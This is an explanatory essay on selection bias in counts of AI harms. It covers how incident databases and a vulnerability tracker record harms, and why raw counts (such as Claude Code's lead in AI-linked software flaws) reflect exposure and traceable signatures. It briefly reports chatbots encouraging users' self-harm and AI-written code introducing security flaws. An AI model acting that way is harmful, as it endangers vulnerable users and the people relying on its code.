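# Selection bias in counting harms attributed to AI systems

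## What does a count of AI harms measure?

Several organisations count harms attributed to artificial intelligence. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive, compile their list mostly from news stories that contributors submit. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news articles. Both count AI incidents, which are roughly events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. These counts are open to selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a data set differ systematically from those left out. A harm is counted only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and records it, and this happens more often for some systems than for others. A system may have many recorded incidents because it is dangerous, because millions of people use it, or because its mistakes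 are easy to trace.

Suppose people use two AI systems, A and B, 10 million times each. A does harm in 1 use out of 10,000, which makes 1,000 harms. Half of them are recorded, so its count is 500. B does harm in 3 uses out of 10,000, which makes 3,000 harms, but only 5% of them are recorded, so its count is 150. The counts make A look 3.3 times as dangerous as B, although A does harm only a third as often.

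### The terms of a count

The general relation behind the example is:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability + false attributions

Exposure is how much people use a system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "the opportunity for harm to occur". Sensible units are miles for a driverless car and conversations for a chatbot. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and it is usually what people want to know when they ask whether a system is safe. The recording probability is the chance that the count includes a harm and attributes it to the system that caused it. A false attribution is a harm that the count attributes to an AI system that did not cause it. The formula also assumes that the count contains no duplicates.

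According to Mengesha and colleagues, a raw count mixes together the first three terms. False attributions need their own term because they can occur when the system did no harm. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, warns that a report in its database of bad reactions to drugs does not establish that the drug caused the reaction. AI records have the same problem. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to revise or remove an entry when later reporting undermines it, and give the example of a forged forensic report. If a harm that B caused is recorded against A, the error affects a comparison of the two twice, because A's count is one too high and B's is one too low.

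Leave false attributions aside for a moment and divide one count by the other:

count A / count B = (exposure A / exposure B) × (harm rate A / harm rate B) × (recording probability A / recording probability B)

For the two invented systems this is 1 × 1/3 × 10, or 3.3. The middle factor, the ratio of harm rates, is the one that matters for safety, but the factor of 10 outweighs it. False attributions add another source of error, even when each system has the same number of them. Fifty false reports against each system would raise the counts to 550 and 200 and lower the ratio from 3.3 to 2.75, with no change in either system. Unless errors happen to cancel, the ratio of two counts equals the ratio of two harm rates only if exposure and recording probability are the same for both systems and false attributions make up the same share of both counts.

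The number of harms can rise while the rate of harm falls, if exposure grows faster. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, using the crash reports that US regulators require for driverless cars. They estimate that the cars' total mileage grew faster, from about 57 million to about 187 million, so incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is uncertain because the team had to extrapolate the 2025 figure from industry announcements, but that figure would have to be about 70% too high for the fall to disappear.

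Recording probability can be the larger problem, and in one case from the same paper it is close to zero. The harm is a conversation in which a chatbot encourages a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database found two individual cases from 2024 and six from 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there were actually 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, based on OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT and the assumption that other chatbots behave alike. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm grew from about 4 million to 12 million. So the recorded cases tripled, the estimated harm grew 1.7-fold, and the estimated harm rate fell by almost half. The estimate depends heavily on one company's numbers, but no plausible correction would close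 a gap between six and four million. The reason for the gap is fairly clear, since a bad reply seldom makes the news unless someone is physically hurt.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe a harm's route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. In one of their examples of a harm that does not get through, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes.

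The first step is detection, which is hard in the credit example because each applicant sees a single refusal and nobody sees the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependency and subtle persuasion, which build up slowly and rarely produce an event that anyone could report. The second step is attribution, in which someone recognises the harm as an AI failure. That usually takes a trace, meaning evidence such as a log, watermark or signature that links an outcome to a particular AI system. Then somebody has to create a record, and the record has to survive. In the credit example, the lender eventually replaces the model, and no one ever formally names the problem. If a record exists, it must reach a person who will report it, which is the disclosure filter. The database must then capture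 that report, and for databases that rely on news this mostly means that a journalist wrote about it, probably in English. Last, the event must fit the database's scope.

Epidemiologists divide missed cases more coarsely. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* separates sick people who never seek care (under-ascertainment) from those who seek care but whose cases go unreported (underreporting). Similarly, a law that obliges companies to report the AI incidents they know about can reduce underreporting, but it doesn't capture harms that nobody has detected or connected to AI.

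Comparing products also requires more information than the attribution filter does. Atherton and McGregor accept entries in which the exact model is unknown if the source establishes that AI was involved. A harm in such an entry can pass all six filters without adding to any product's count.

Because a harm must pass every filter to be counted, the losses compound. If each of the six filters lets through 80% of the harms that reach it, 26% are left at the end, and if each lets through 70%, 12% are left. The tenfold gap in recording between the invented systems can therefore arise without a dramatic failure at any filter, if A's harms pass each one 89% of the time and B's pass 61% of the time.

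Mengesha and colleagues do not quantify their filters, but a public health study quantifies a chain of the same length. In *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023) followed infections outside long-term care homes from March to May 2020, when the city rationed tests.

| Step | Share that passed | Left of 1,000 infections |
|---|---|---|
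| Had symptoms | 83% | 834 |
| Met the criteria for a test | 43% | 362 |
| Sought care | 37% | 132 |
| Got a test | 70% | 92 |
| Tested positive | 79% | 73 |
| Reached the public health authority | 80% | 58 |

Their simulation, which carries the uncertainty in each step through to the end, gives 18 infections for every reported case, with a plausible range of 12 to 29. The estimate multiplies several shares together, so an error in any one of them passes into the result. The share of people seeking care who got a test is doubtful. It was only about 17% in the team's own survey, but the researchers thought this too low and used a figure of 75% from an earlier influenza pandemic. Had they used 17%, they would have estimated around 70 infections per reported case.

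### What counts as an incident

The scope filter depends on a definition, and the two best-known databases use different ones. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Editors decide whether a system is implicated by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI (a but-for test). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definition, which covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The qualifying harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

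The main disagreement is over near misses. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power just in time, the event counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database but as a hazard under the OECD's definitions, which use that term for something that could plausibly lead to an incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, so counting both gives a total 58% higher than counting incidents alone.

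The definitions also differ in smaller ways. Perset and Aranda include harm from building a system, such as copyright infringement in training, whereas Atherton and McGregor exclude events whose only link to AI is that someone collected data for training. Only the AI Incident Database's definition includes the word "alleged", but the difference is smaller in practice because the OECD does not verify the news stories behind its entries, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and chose one for their own work that includes near misses.

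Even with a definition, someone has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family. In the chatbot search above, 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because some entries summarised whole classes of conversation. A count of entries is therefore not a count of harms, and the formula holds only if the analyst uses the same unit throughout.

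### Equal and unequal undercounting

A record that misses most harms can still give an accurate comparison of two systems if it misses the same share from each. If it included 5% of the harms from both invented systems, it would show 50 for A and 150 for B, which is the true ratio of one to three. The totals would still be one-twentieth of the true numbers, which would mislead anyone deciding how much to spend on the problem.

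Comparing systems by their harm counts goes wrong when the share of harms that goes unrecorded differs between them. With equal exposure and no false attributions, the safer system looks worse if its harms are more likely to be recorded by a larger factor than it is safer. For example, if system A causes a third as many harms as system B, A will have the higher count when its harms are more than three times as likely to be recorded.

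Ecologists face this problem when they count animals. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science* explains that a site with few animals and a high chance of spotting each one can produce the same count as a site with many animals and a low chance. *Spatial Variation in Abundance Parameters of a Federally Threatened Groundwater Salamander*, a study of creeks in Texas, compares raw counts because the team recaptured too few salamanders to estimate the chance of spotting one. This comparison assumes that the chance is, on average, the same across the places compared, and the study acknowledges that amphibian surveys commonly violate that assumption.

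The assumption looks even less reliable for AI. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking reply from an American chatbot to reach a database far more easily than the slow damage of a credit-scoring model. This difference can distort a comparison even if nobody hides anything. Suppose the record includes half of all sudden, visible harms and a twentieth of slow, diffuse ones, whoever causes them. If A causes only sudden, visible harms and B causes only slow, diffuse ones, the counts are the 500 and 150 from the opening example.

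Companies differ in visibility as well. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking firms. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of public disclosures about AI agents, says that "Counts track who publishes". For example, vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible than the rest, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reward openness. These judgements about how the data come in don't measure how much recording differs, but they are reason enough not to assume that undercounting is equal until someone shows that it is.

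As a partial solution, Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing a type of harm with its own past, because a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out. But the bias can change. In Toronto, health authorities widened the criteria for a test as the spring went on, and the number of people with symptoms for each reported case fell from about 23 before mid-March to about 12 in April and May. Reported cases could have doubled with no change in the amount of illness. The FDA also lists publicity among the things that affect whether anyone reports a drug reaction, and publicity about AI changes over time.

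### Why more reports do not help

Making a database bigger does not necessarily correct its selection bias. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, checked three surveys of American adults against the official count of first COVID-19 vaccinations. The largest drew about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, and by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4 points. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been. It also ranked the states poorly at first. In March its ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the official one, where 1 means perfect agreement, though this rose to 0.78 by May.

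Bradley and colleagues break the error of such an estimate into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of cases in the data, and σ is how much the population varies. The important factor is ρ, the correlation between having a certain answer and ending up in the data. Random sampling keeps ρ near zero. Without it, a large n mainly shrinks the margin of error around a wrong number, which makes people more confident in that number.

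The formula applies to the invented systems if the question is what share of all harms A causes. The true share is 1,000 out of 4,000, or 25%, but in the record it is 500 out of 650, or 77%. The error of 52 points is the product of ρ (0.53), the square root (2.27) and σ (0.43). A single harm drawn at random from the full 4,000 would give an estimate of either 0% or 100%, with an average error of 38 points, which is still smaller than the error from the 650 records.

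If the same channel runs ten times as long and nothing else changes, the counts become 5,000 and 1,500, and the ratio is still 3.3. The usual 95% confidence interval narrows from 2.8–4.0 to 3.1–3.5, but the true ratio of harm rates is 0.33, far outside both intervals. Having the database's editors work twice as hard doesn't help either if it doubles both recording probabilities. They would then record all 1,000 of A's original harms and 300 of B's 3,000, and the ratio would still be 3.3. Further effort would start to bring the ratio closer to the true one only after that point, because all of A's harms would already be recorded and only B's count could rise.

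## Why does one coding tool top the list of AI-linked software flaws?

Most software projects keep their history as a series of commits, which are recorded changes, each with an author and a message. When someone finds a security flaw, anyone who can see that history can look up which commit introduced it. But an AI tool's name appears in a commit only if the tool or its user puts it there, and tools differ greatly in how often that happens.

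Georgia Tech's SSLab has kept a public tally of flaws in AI-written code, the *Vibe Security Radar*, since May 2025. The name comes from vibe coding, the practice of letting an AI write software without reading the result closely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March, and 74 in all since the project began. By 24 March the total was 78.

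Intelligibberish's *AI Coding Tools Are Flooding Open Source With Security Holes* attributes 49 of the 74 cases to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 15 to GitHub Copilot. That is a ratio of 3.3, the same as between the invented systems A and B. The ratio is higher for the March cases, with 27 for Claude Code and 4 for Copilot, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*.

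### From a flaw to a signature

The team starts from published advisories, which are notices that software has a security flaw. Many have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For each advisory, the team's software looks for the commit that fixed the flaw. By 24 March it had scanned 46,831 advisories and found a fix for only 24% of them, so about three-quarters dropped out before any check for AI involvement.

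The software next traces where the faulty lines came from. Git, the program that stores most projects' histories, has a "blame" command that shows which commit last changed each line. The software runs this command on the code that the fix altered, then checks the resulting commits for the signature of any of 40 AI tools. A signature might be a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author, or a bot's email address.

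Finally, a language model reads the fix to work out what went wrong, and judges whether the signed commit caused the flaw or only touched the same file. Georgia Tech SSLab puts the precision of a first screening at about 80%, and has an AI agent with access to the project's history investigate the remaining cases. Some errors still get through, according to Vibe Security Radar's list of limitations.

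One case comes from OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can control through chat apps. For one of these apps, OpenClaw checked users against an approved list but also accepted matches on display names, which anyone can change. An attacker could get in by choosing a display name that matched an approved entry. The tracker attributes this flaw to Claude Code. If the same code had come from a tool that doesn't sign its code, or if the developer had deleted the signature, the tracker would not have recorded the case.

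The rise from 6 cases to 35 is also hard to interpret, because people are reporting more flaws of every kind. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had reviewed 10,492 advisories from the first nine months of 2026, against fewer than 3,700 from each of the three previous years. With that much more reporting, the number of AI-linked cases would have grown even if AI tools had written the same code as before.

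### The missing signatures

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code tops the list mostly because it "always leaves a signature". Copilot's inline suggestions, which appear as a programmer types, leave no trace. But Copilot also has an agent that commits from its own account and is easy to spot. This is probably why *Bad Vibes*, Georgia Tech's account of the project, names Claude Code and Copilot as the tools with the clearest signatures.

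AI coding tools do not always sign the code they help write. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can replace Claude Code's signature with any text they like and can switch Cursor's off. Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. The probability that a tool's flaws are recorded as AI-linked can therefore jump from one month to the next because of a settings change, even if the code it writes stays the same.

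Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times the tally, or roughly 400 to 700, though this range is best treated as an informed guess. The main example is again OpenClaw, which had over 300 advisories at the time. Zhao says its developers rely heavily on AI, but they had stripped out most of the traces, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. OpenClaw's advisories therefore outnumber its confirmed cases by about 15 to 1. That is above Zhao's five to ten, but some of OpenClaw's flaws may have nothing to do with AI, and other projects may strip out fewer traces.

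Zhao also finds it implausible that AI caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits, so AI code would have to be far safer than human code. Zhao's conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison makes the low count look more surprising than it is. If only about a quarter of the advisories have a fix to trace, the 74 cases are about 0.7% of those in which the team could have found anything. Many of the flaws that people report in any given month are also in code older than Claude Code, which only came out in 2025.

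Multiplying every tool's count by five or ten does not change the ranking. Copilot would rank above Claude Code only if Claude Code's flaws were more than 3.3 times as likely to be recorded as Copilot's.

The obvious remedy is to recognise AI code by its style, and the Georgia Tech team is working on this. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. Its classifier told five coding agents apart with an F1 score of 97.2%, where F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. But the classifier only had to identify which of the five agents had done the work, while the Radar would first have to tell AI commits from human ones, which is much harder.

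Horikawa and colleagues tested whether AI commits can be identified without their signatures. They removed the signatures and trained detectors to find these commits among human commits from the same projects. About 6% of the commits came from AI agents, and at that share the best detector's precision was 33%, so two out of three commits it flagged had never carried an AI signature. A few of those may have been unsigned AI work, in which case the detector's true precision was somewhat higher. Detectors also struggled with tools they had not seen in training. One that relied on the wording of messages and code did barely better than chance on Claude Code. For now, counts of AI-linked flaws therefore leave out most flaws in AI-written code that has no signature.

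### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how much the choice of trace matters. They searched an archive of more than 180 million software projects for signs of AI tools and sorted the signs into four kinds:

- **A bot account.** The tool commits under a name and email address of its own. OpenHands works this way.
- **A signature in the message.** Replit, for example, adds the words "Generated by Replit".
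- **A tag on the human author's name.** Aider adds "(aider)" after the developer's name.
- **A settings file.** This shows that someone set the tool up in a project, but not which code it wrote, or whether anyone used it.

A search for any one of these finds some tools and misses others. Aider had left only 4 settings files in the whole archive by December 2024, but its name tag appeared on 25,215 commits by 355 developers. Cursor had settings files in 28,909 projects but no identifiable commits. Copilot had settings files in 92,276 projects and traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits, though this was before its agent became common.

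Claude Code leaves several kinds of trace, including a bot account and signatures in commit messages. In the data up to autumn 2025, a search for the bot account found 28,154 commits. When Khosravani and Mockus added message signatures, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many, and Claude Code moved from fifth place among AI agents to second. In a hand-checked sample that covered several tools, only 75% of the message matches were correct, but if the same rate held for Claude Code, the total would still be about 23 times the bot-account count. Neither method can find unsigned commits, and Khosravani and Mockus do not know how many there are.

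The Radar checks both bot accounts and message signatures, so it avoids this thirtyfold undercount. If the team had checked only bot accounts, as many studies of AI coding do, it would have counted about two Claude Code cases instead of 49, and Copilot would have topped the list. This estimate assumes that flaws are spread evenly over Claude Code's commits.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, leaves its traces in pull requests rather than commits. Developers often submit changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a separate data set of pull requests by AI agents.

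| Tool | Pull requests | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot (agent) | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex is by far the largest tool in one column and barely appears in the other. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to squash merging, in which a maintainer accepts a pull request by combining its commits into a single new one, often losing the AI tool's name. Claude Code mostly commits directly, so its name remains. The two columns cover slightly different periods, but that can't explain gaps of this size. Of the 84,704 projects in which AIDev found Codex, the search of commits found only 37.

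The Radar attributed none of its 35 March cases to Codex, yet a tool with over 800,000 pull requests in eight months very likely contributed to at least one published flaw. The Radar's software tries to retrieve the original commits behind squash merges from GitHub, but that only helps if those commits carried a signature. Horikawa and colleagues left Codex out of their study because their signature rules could not identify its commits.

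The channel also affects what kind of work a tool appears to do. Devin, another autonomous coding agent, leaves many traces in both pull requests and direct commits. Among its pull requests whose titles state a type of work, 45% add features and 27% fix bugs. Among its direct commits, 21% add features and 46% fix bugs. Khosravani and Mockus used the same classifier for both, although the two samples come from different sets of projects. If new features and bug fixes introduce security flaws at different rates, a comparison of Codex and Claude Code partly reflects the kind of work counted for each.

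An older study, Schreiber and Tippe's *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), used a different trace of AI use and found a different leader. In February 2024, they searched GitHub for comments in which programmers credited an AI tool, with phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". Of the 7,703 files left after filtering, 91.5% credited ChatGPT and 7.5% credited Copilot, which they describe as one of the most widely adopted coding assistants. They suggest that market share, attribution habits and typical uses could all contribute to the difference. A programmer who copies a whole function from a chat window has an obvious moment to credit the tool, while one who accepts half a line from Copilot every few minutes does not. Ranking the tools by number of flaws would have put ChatGPT first simply because it had far more files in the sample.

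### Heavy use

Signatures are one possible reason for Claude Code's lead, but The Register attributes it to the tool's surge in popularity. Zhao put the tool's total at over 15 million commits on GitHub. A tool used that much will produce many flaws even if its code is good.

In principle it is possible to correct for use and for signing at the same time, by dividing the flaws in signed commits by the number of signed commits. Suppose a tool signs half of its commits. The Radar then misses half of its flaws, but the count of its commits is too low by half as well, and the two errors cancel:

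flaws found in signed commits / signed commits = flaw rate × chance that a flaw is published and traced

This works only if signed and unsigned commits are equally likely to contain flaws, and if flaws from both tools are equally likely to be published. The second condition may not hold if one tool is used more often for software that security researchers examine closely.

Finding the right number of commits is harder. With the figures from Khosravani and Mockus, Claude Code has 58 recorded flaws per million commits, more than four times Copilot's 13. But Horikawa and colleagues counted signed commits in 1,226 established projects between June 2025 and August 2026, and found 141,034 from Claude Code and 27,179 from Copilot. If that five-to-one ratio held everywhere, Claude Code would have about a third fewer recorded flaws per commit than Copilot.

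Both calculations have serious faults. The first uses commits up to autumn 2025, but most of the flaws became known in 2026, when Claude Code's use was growing fast. The second uses only projects that began before April 2020, which leaves out newer ones like OpenClaw. The tally cannot show which tool has the higher rate until someone counts signed commits in the same projects and months that the flaws come from.

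A single project's choice of tool can also skew a list this short. Five of the ten most recent cases on the tracker on 24 March came from OpenClaw, and all five were attributed to Claude Code. If the same is true of all the 20 or so confirmed OpenClaw cases, excluding them would leave Claude Code with about 29 cases to Copilot's 15, cutting its lead from 3.3-fold to less than twofold.

### Worse code

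Claude Code may still write more dangerous code than other tools. The cleanest way to find out is to generate code in a test, where its source is known without relying on signatures. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports such a test, run by the researcher Ilya Kabanov and funded by the security company Checkmarx. Kabanov gave 200 tasks to one model from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and two from Google. The models wrote code that worked and avoided the flaw in question only 24% to 36% of the time. Their failure rates, 64% to 76%, are much too close together to produce a 3.3-fold gap. The test is a limited guide to the tally, though, because it measured models on set tasks, while the Radar's cases come from tools that people used on real projects.

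Evidence from real projects points the same way, but it again depends on signatures. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,600 signed commits from five tools, including Claude and Copilot, and ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit. The share of commits that introduced at least one problem ranged from 7.5% to 14.8% depending on the tool, so the worst tool's rate was about twice the best tool's. However, 89% of the problems were "code smells", meaning code that works but is hard to maintain, and these are weak evidence of security flaws.

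Khosravani and Mockus tried a rougher measure of defects. When a person fixed a bug, they checked whether an AI tool had made the previous commit to the same file. If AI commits cause bugs as often as other commits do, their share of these previous commits should match their share of all commits in the project. Claude Code's share of the previous commits was only 0.33 times its share of all commits. In a project where it made 30% of the commits, it would have made about 10% of those that came just before a human bug fix. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

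At face value, this means that AI commits lead to fewer bugs than human ones, but Khosravani and Mockus regard it as the weakest of their evidence on quality. Their archive lacked between 15% and 46% of recent commits, so the previous commit on record was often not the real one. The measure also ignores any bug that an AI tool later fixed, and there could be many of these, since 55% of Claude Code's commits look like bug fixes. It also covers bugs in general, most of which are not security flaws. The result is evidence against the idea that AI tools are adding huge numbers of defects to projects, but it doesn't establish that Claude Code's code is safer than Copilot's.

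Claude leads the list of AI-linked repairs as well as the list of AI-linked flaws. Segal and colleagues looked for AI signatures in the commits that advisories cite, which are often the ones that fixed the flaw. After they discarded 29 advisories in which the detection software had mistaken a person's name for a tool's, 448 remained in which a commit directly credited an AI tool. Claude appeared most often, followed by Copilot and Cursor. Heavy use and reliable signatures would put a tool at the top of both lists, whereas bad code would not explain a lead in repairs.

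## Which harms reach the public AI incident databases?

A software project's history can show which commit introduced a flaw, but there is rarely a comparable record when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a fake video ruins someone's reputation. Researchers who count such harms mostly use public databases compiled from the news, so their counts depend on what journalists choose to cover and how each database turns articles into entries.

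### How the databases are built

The AI Incident Database is one of the three collections researchers cite most often. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post to it. Human editors decide whether the event qualifies and group all reports of it under one entry. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents there in spring 2026. By 21 September, the home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed number 1,697 as the newest entry.

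The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated. It starts from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by the event they cover. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. According to the OECD, a small language model discards the events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match. On 2 December 2026 the monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards.

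The third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is an independent repository. Like the AI Incident Database, it relies on manual submission and review, but it also covers controversies.

A fourth project, the AI Incident Tracker, takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that language models read the database's reports and rate each incident for 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. These ratings involve a lot of judgement. The Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated the severity of 10 incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models met the low standard of matching the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as the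 reviewers had matched each other.

These sources are not independent. If charts from the MIT tracker and the AI Incident Database show the same trend, that is one piece of evidence, because both use the same incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor also draw on many of the same news stories. Even so, in spring 2026 the monitor held more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, not counting hazards.

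### A few busy contributors

By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them (84%), an average of 40 each. But *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that, in data up to March 2025, most submitters had sent a single report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most active were current or former editors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search the foreign press.

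When a small group covers the news, one person's new interest can change the totals. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. Atherton, an editor there, saw reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and began reading the local press and working backwards through earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people.

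Fourteen of the 15 Kosovo entries are in the roundup's category for political influence, the second largest of ten, with 25 entries. Without them, it would have 11 and tie for sixth place. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occur. The Kosovo entries are valuable because the international press had mostly ignored these cases, but a similar search in a neighbouring country might have turned up just as many.

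Editors can also add incidents years after they happen. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023. In September 2026, editors added the case of a police lieutenant in Kansas who had used licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife. A local television station had reported it in October 2022. A chart of incidents by the date they happened is therefore incomplete for recent years, and a chart by date of entry partly reflects when editors had time to work through old stories.

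The overall trend is also hard to interpret because newspapers will probably report more AI harms as they write more about AI, even if the systems stay the same. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD's monitor, which tracks what the OECD calls "media discourse", also shows incidents getting more media attention, but they have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share does not show that AI is getting safer, because more stories about product launches would also lower it.

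### Sudden harms and slow ones

Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour harms that are sudden and shocking, or novel and obviously due to AI, especially if the victims speak English and have the means to make themselves heard. They expect the databases to miss harms that are slow, that affect many people a little, or that fall on people who live where the media pay little attention and who cannot afford a lawyer. Some harms are in between, such as biased decisions that come to light through lawsuits or academic surveys. These expectations are based on how the databases work, since nobody has a full list of harms to compare the databases with.

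The contents of the public databases are consistent with a bias towards harms that make easy news stories. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Malicious use played a part in 198 (40%), and most of these cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating video, voice or images account for around half of reported incidents. A deepfake of a celebrity is easy to report because the journalist can show readers the fake and explain the harm in a sentence.

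Li and colleagues suspect that, for this reason, the public record overstates the share of deepfakes. They also suspect that it understates the secret use of AI at work and in universities, and the problems that companies find while building a system, because companies seldom have to publish them. Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT tracker arose before a system's release, but this is weak evidence that such problems are underreported, since an unreleased system has few chances to hurt anyone.

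Definitions of an incident exclude some slow harms. Li and colleagues point out that both of their sources define an incident as a single event. AIAAIC's definition also requires the event to be "sudden" and to become public, so it excludes harms that stay private, however serious.

One of the main findings of Li and colleagues is that most generative AI incidents hurt people who were not using the system themselves, typically someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video. But they note that addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking would mostly affect users, and these harms build up too slowly to become events. If the databases recorded them, users might make up a much larger share of the victims. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier found that most of the harm fell on users in 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences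 between generative AI and older systems. They may be right, but a change in what newspapers report could also explain it.

The largest study of harm to children has a similar problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* took 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Researchers gave each incident at most one code for the harm to the individual child:

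| Harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Sexualisation | 316 |
| Sexual exploitation | 131 |
| Addiction or compulsive use | 79 |
| Self-harm | 69 |
| Desensitisation | 0 |

The paper warns that this ranking shows which harms surface in public reporting, and is not evidence that sexualisation outweighs dependency or subtle persuasion. For example, no incidents were coded as desensitisation, possibly because a child who gradually stops being shocked by violent content gives journalists no specific event to report. Desensitisation could also be rare, or it could always have accompanied a more obvious harm that took the incident's only code. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

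Private harms sometimes become public because of a crime or a lawsuit. In Atherton's batch, 11 entries concern chatbots and risks of self-harm or violence, and several involve people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a shooting or stabbing. Chat logs in such cases probably become public because police or lawyers obtain them. If a similar conversation ends without violence, it usually stays between the user and the company.

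The databases do include harms that affect many people, but often as a single entry. Atherton's list has one entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly, and also one for a Florida couple whom scammers tried to trick with an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy. Only 5 of the 148 entries concern prices, employment or profiling, while 27 concern scams and impersonation. The MIT tracker inherits this imbalance, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative states that its severity scale does not capture diffuse harms such as job losses across an economy.

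The bias towards English may be weaker in the OECD monitor, which takes its articles from outlets around the world. Of the first 17 entries on its list on 2 December 2026, six came from Denmark, Egypt, South Korea and Bangladesh. But three of those six were about fakes of actors or singers, whom the press already followed.

### Duplicates and composite entries

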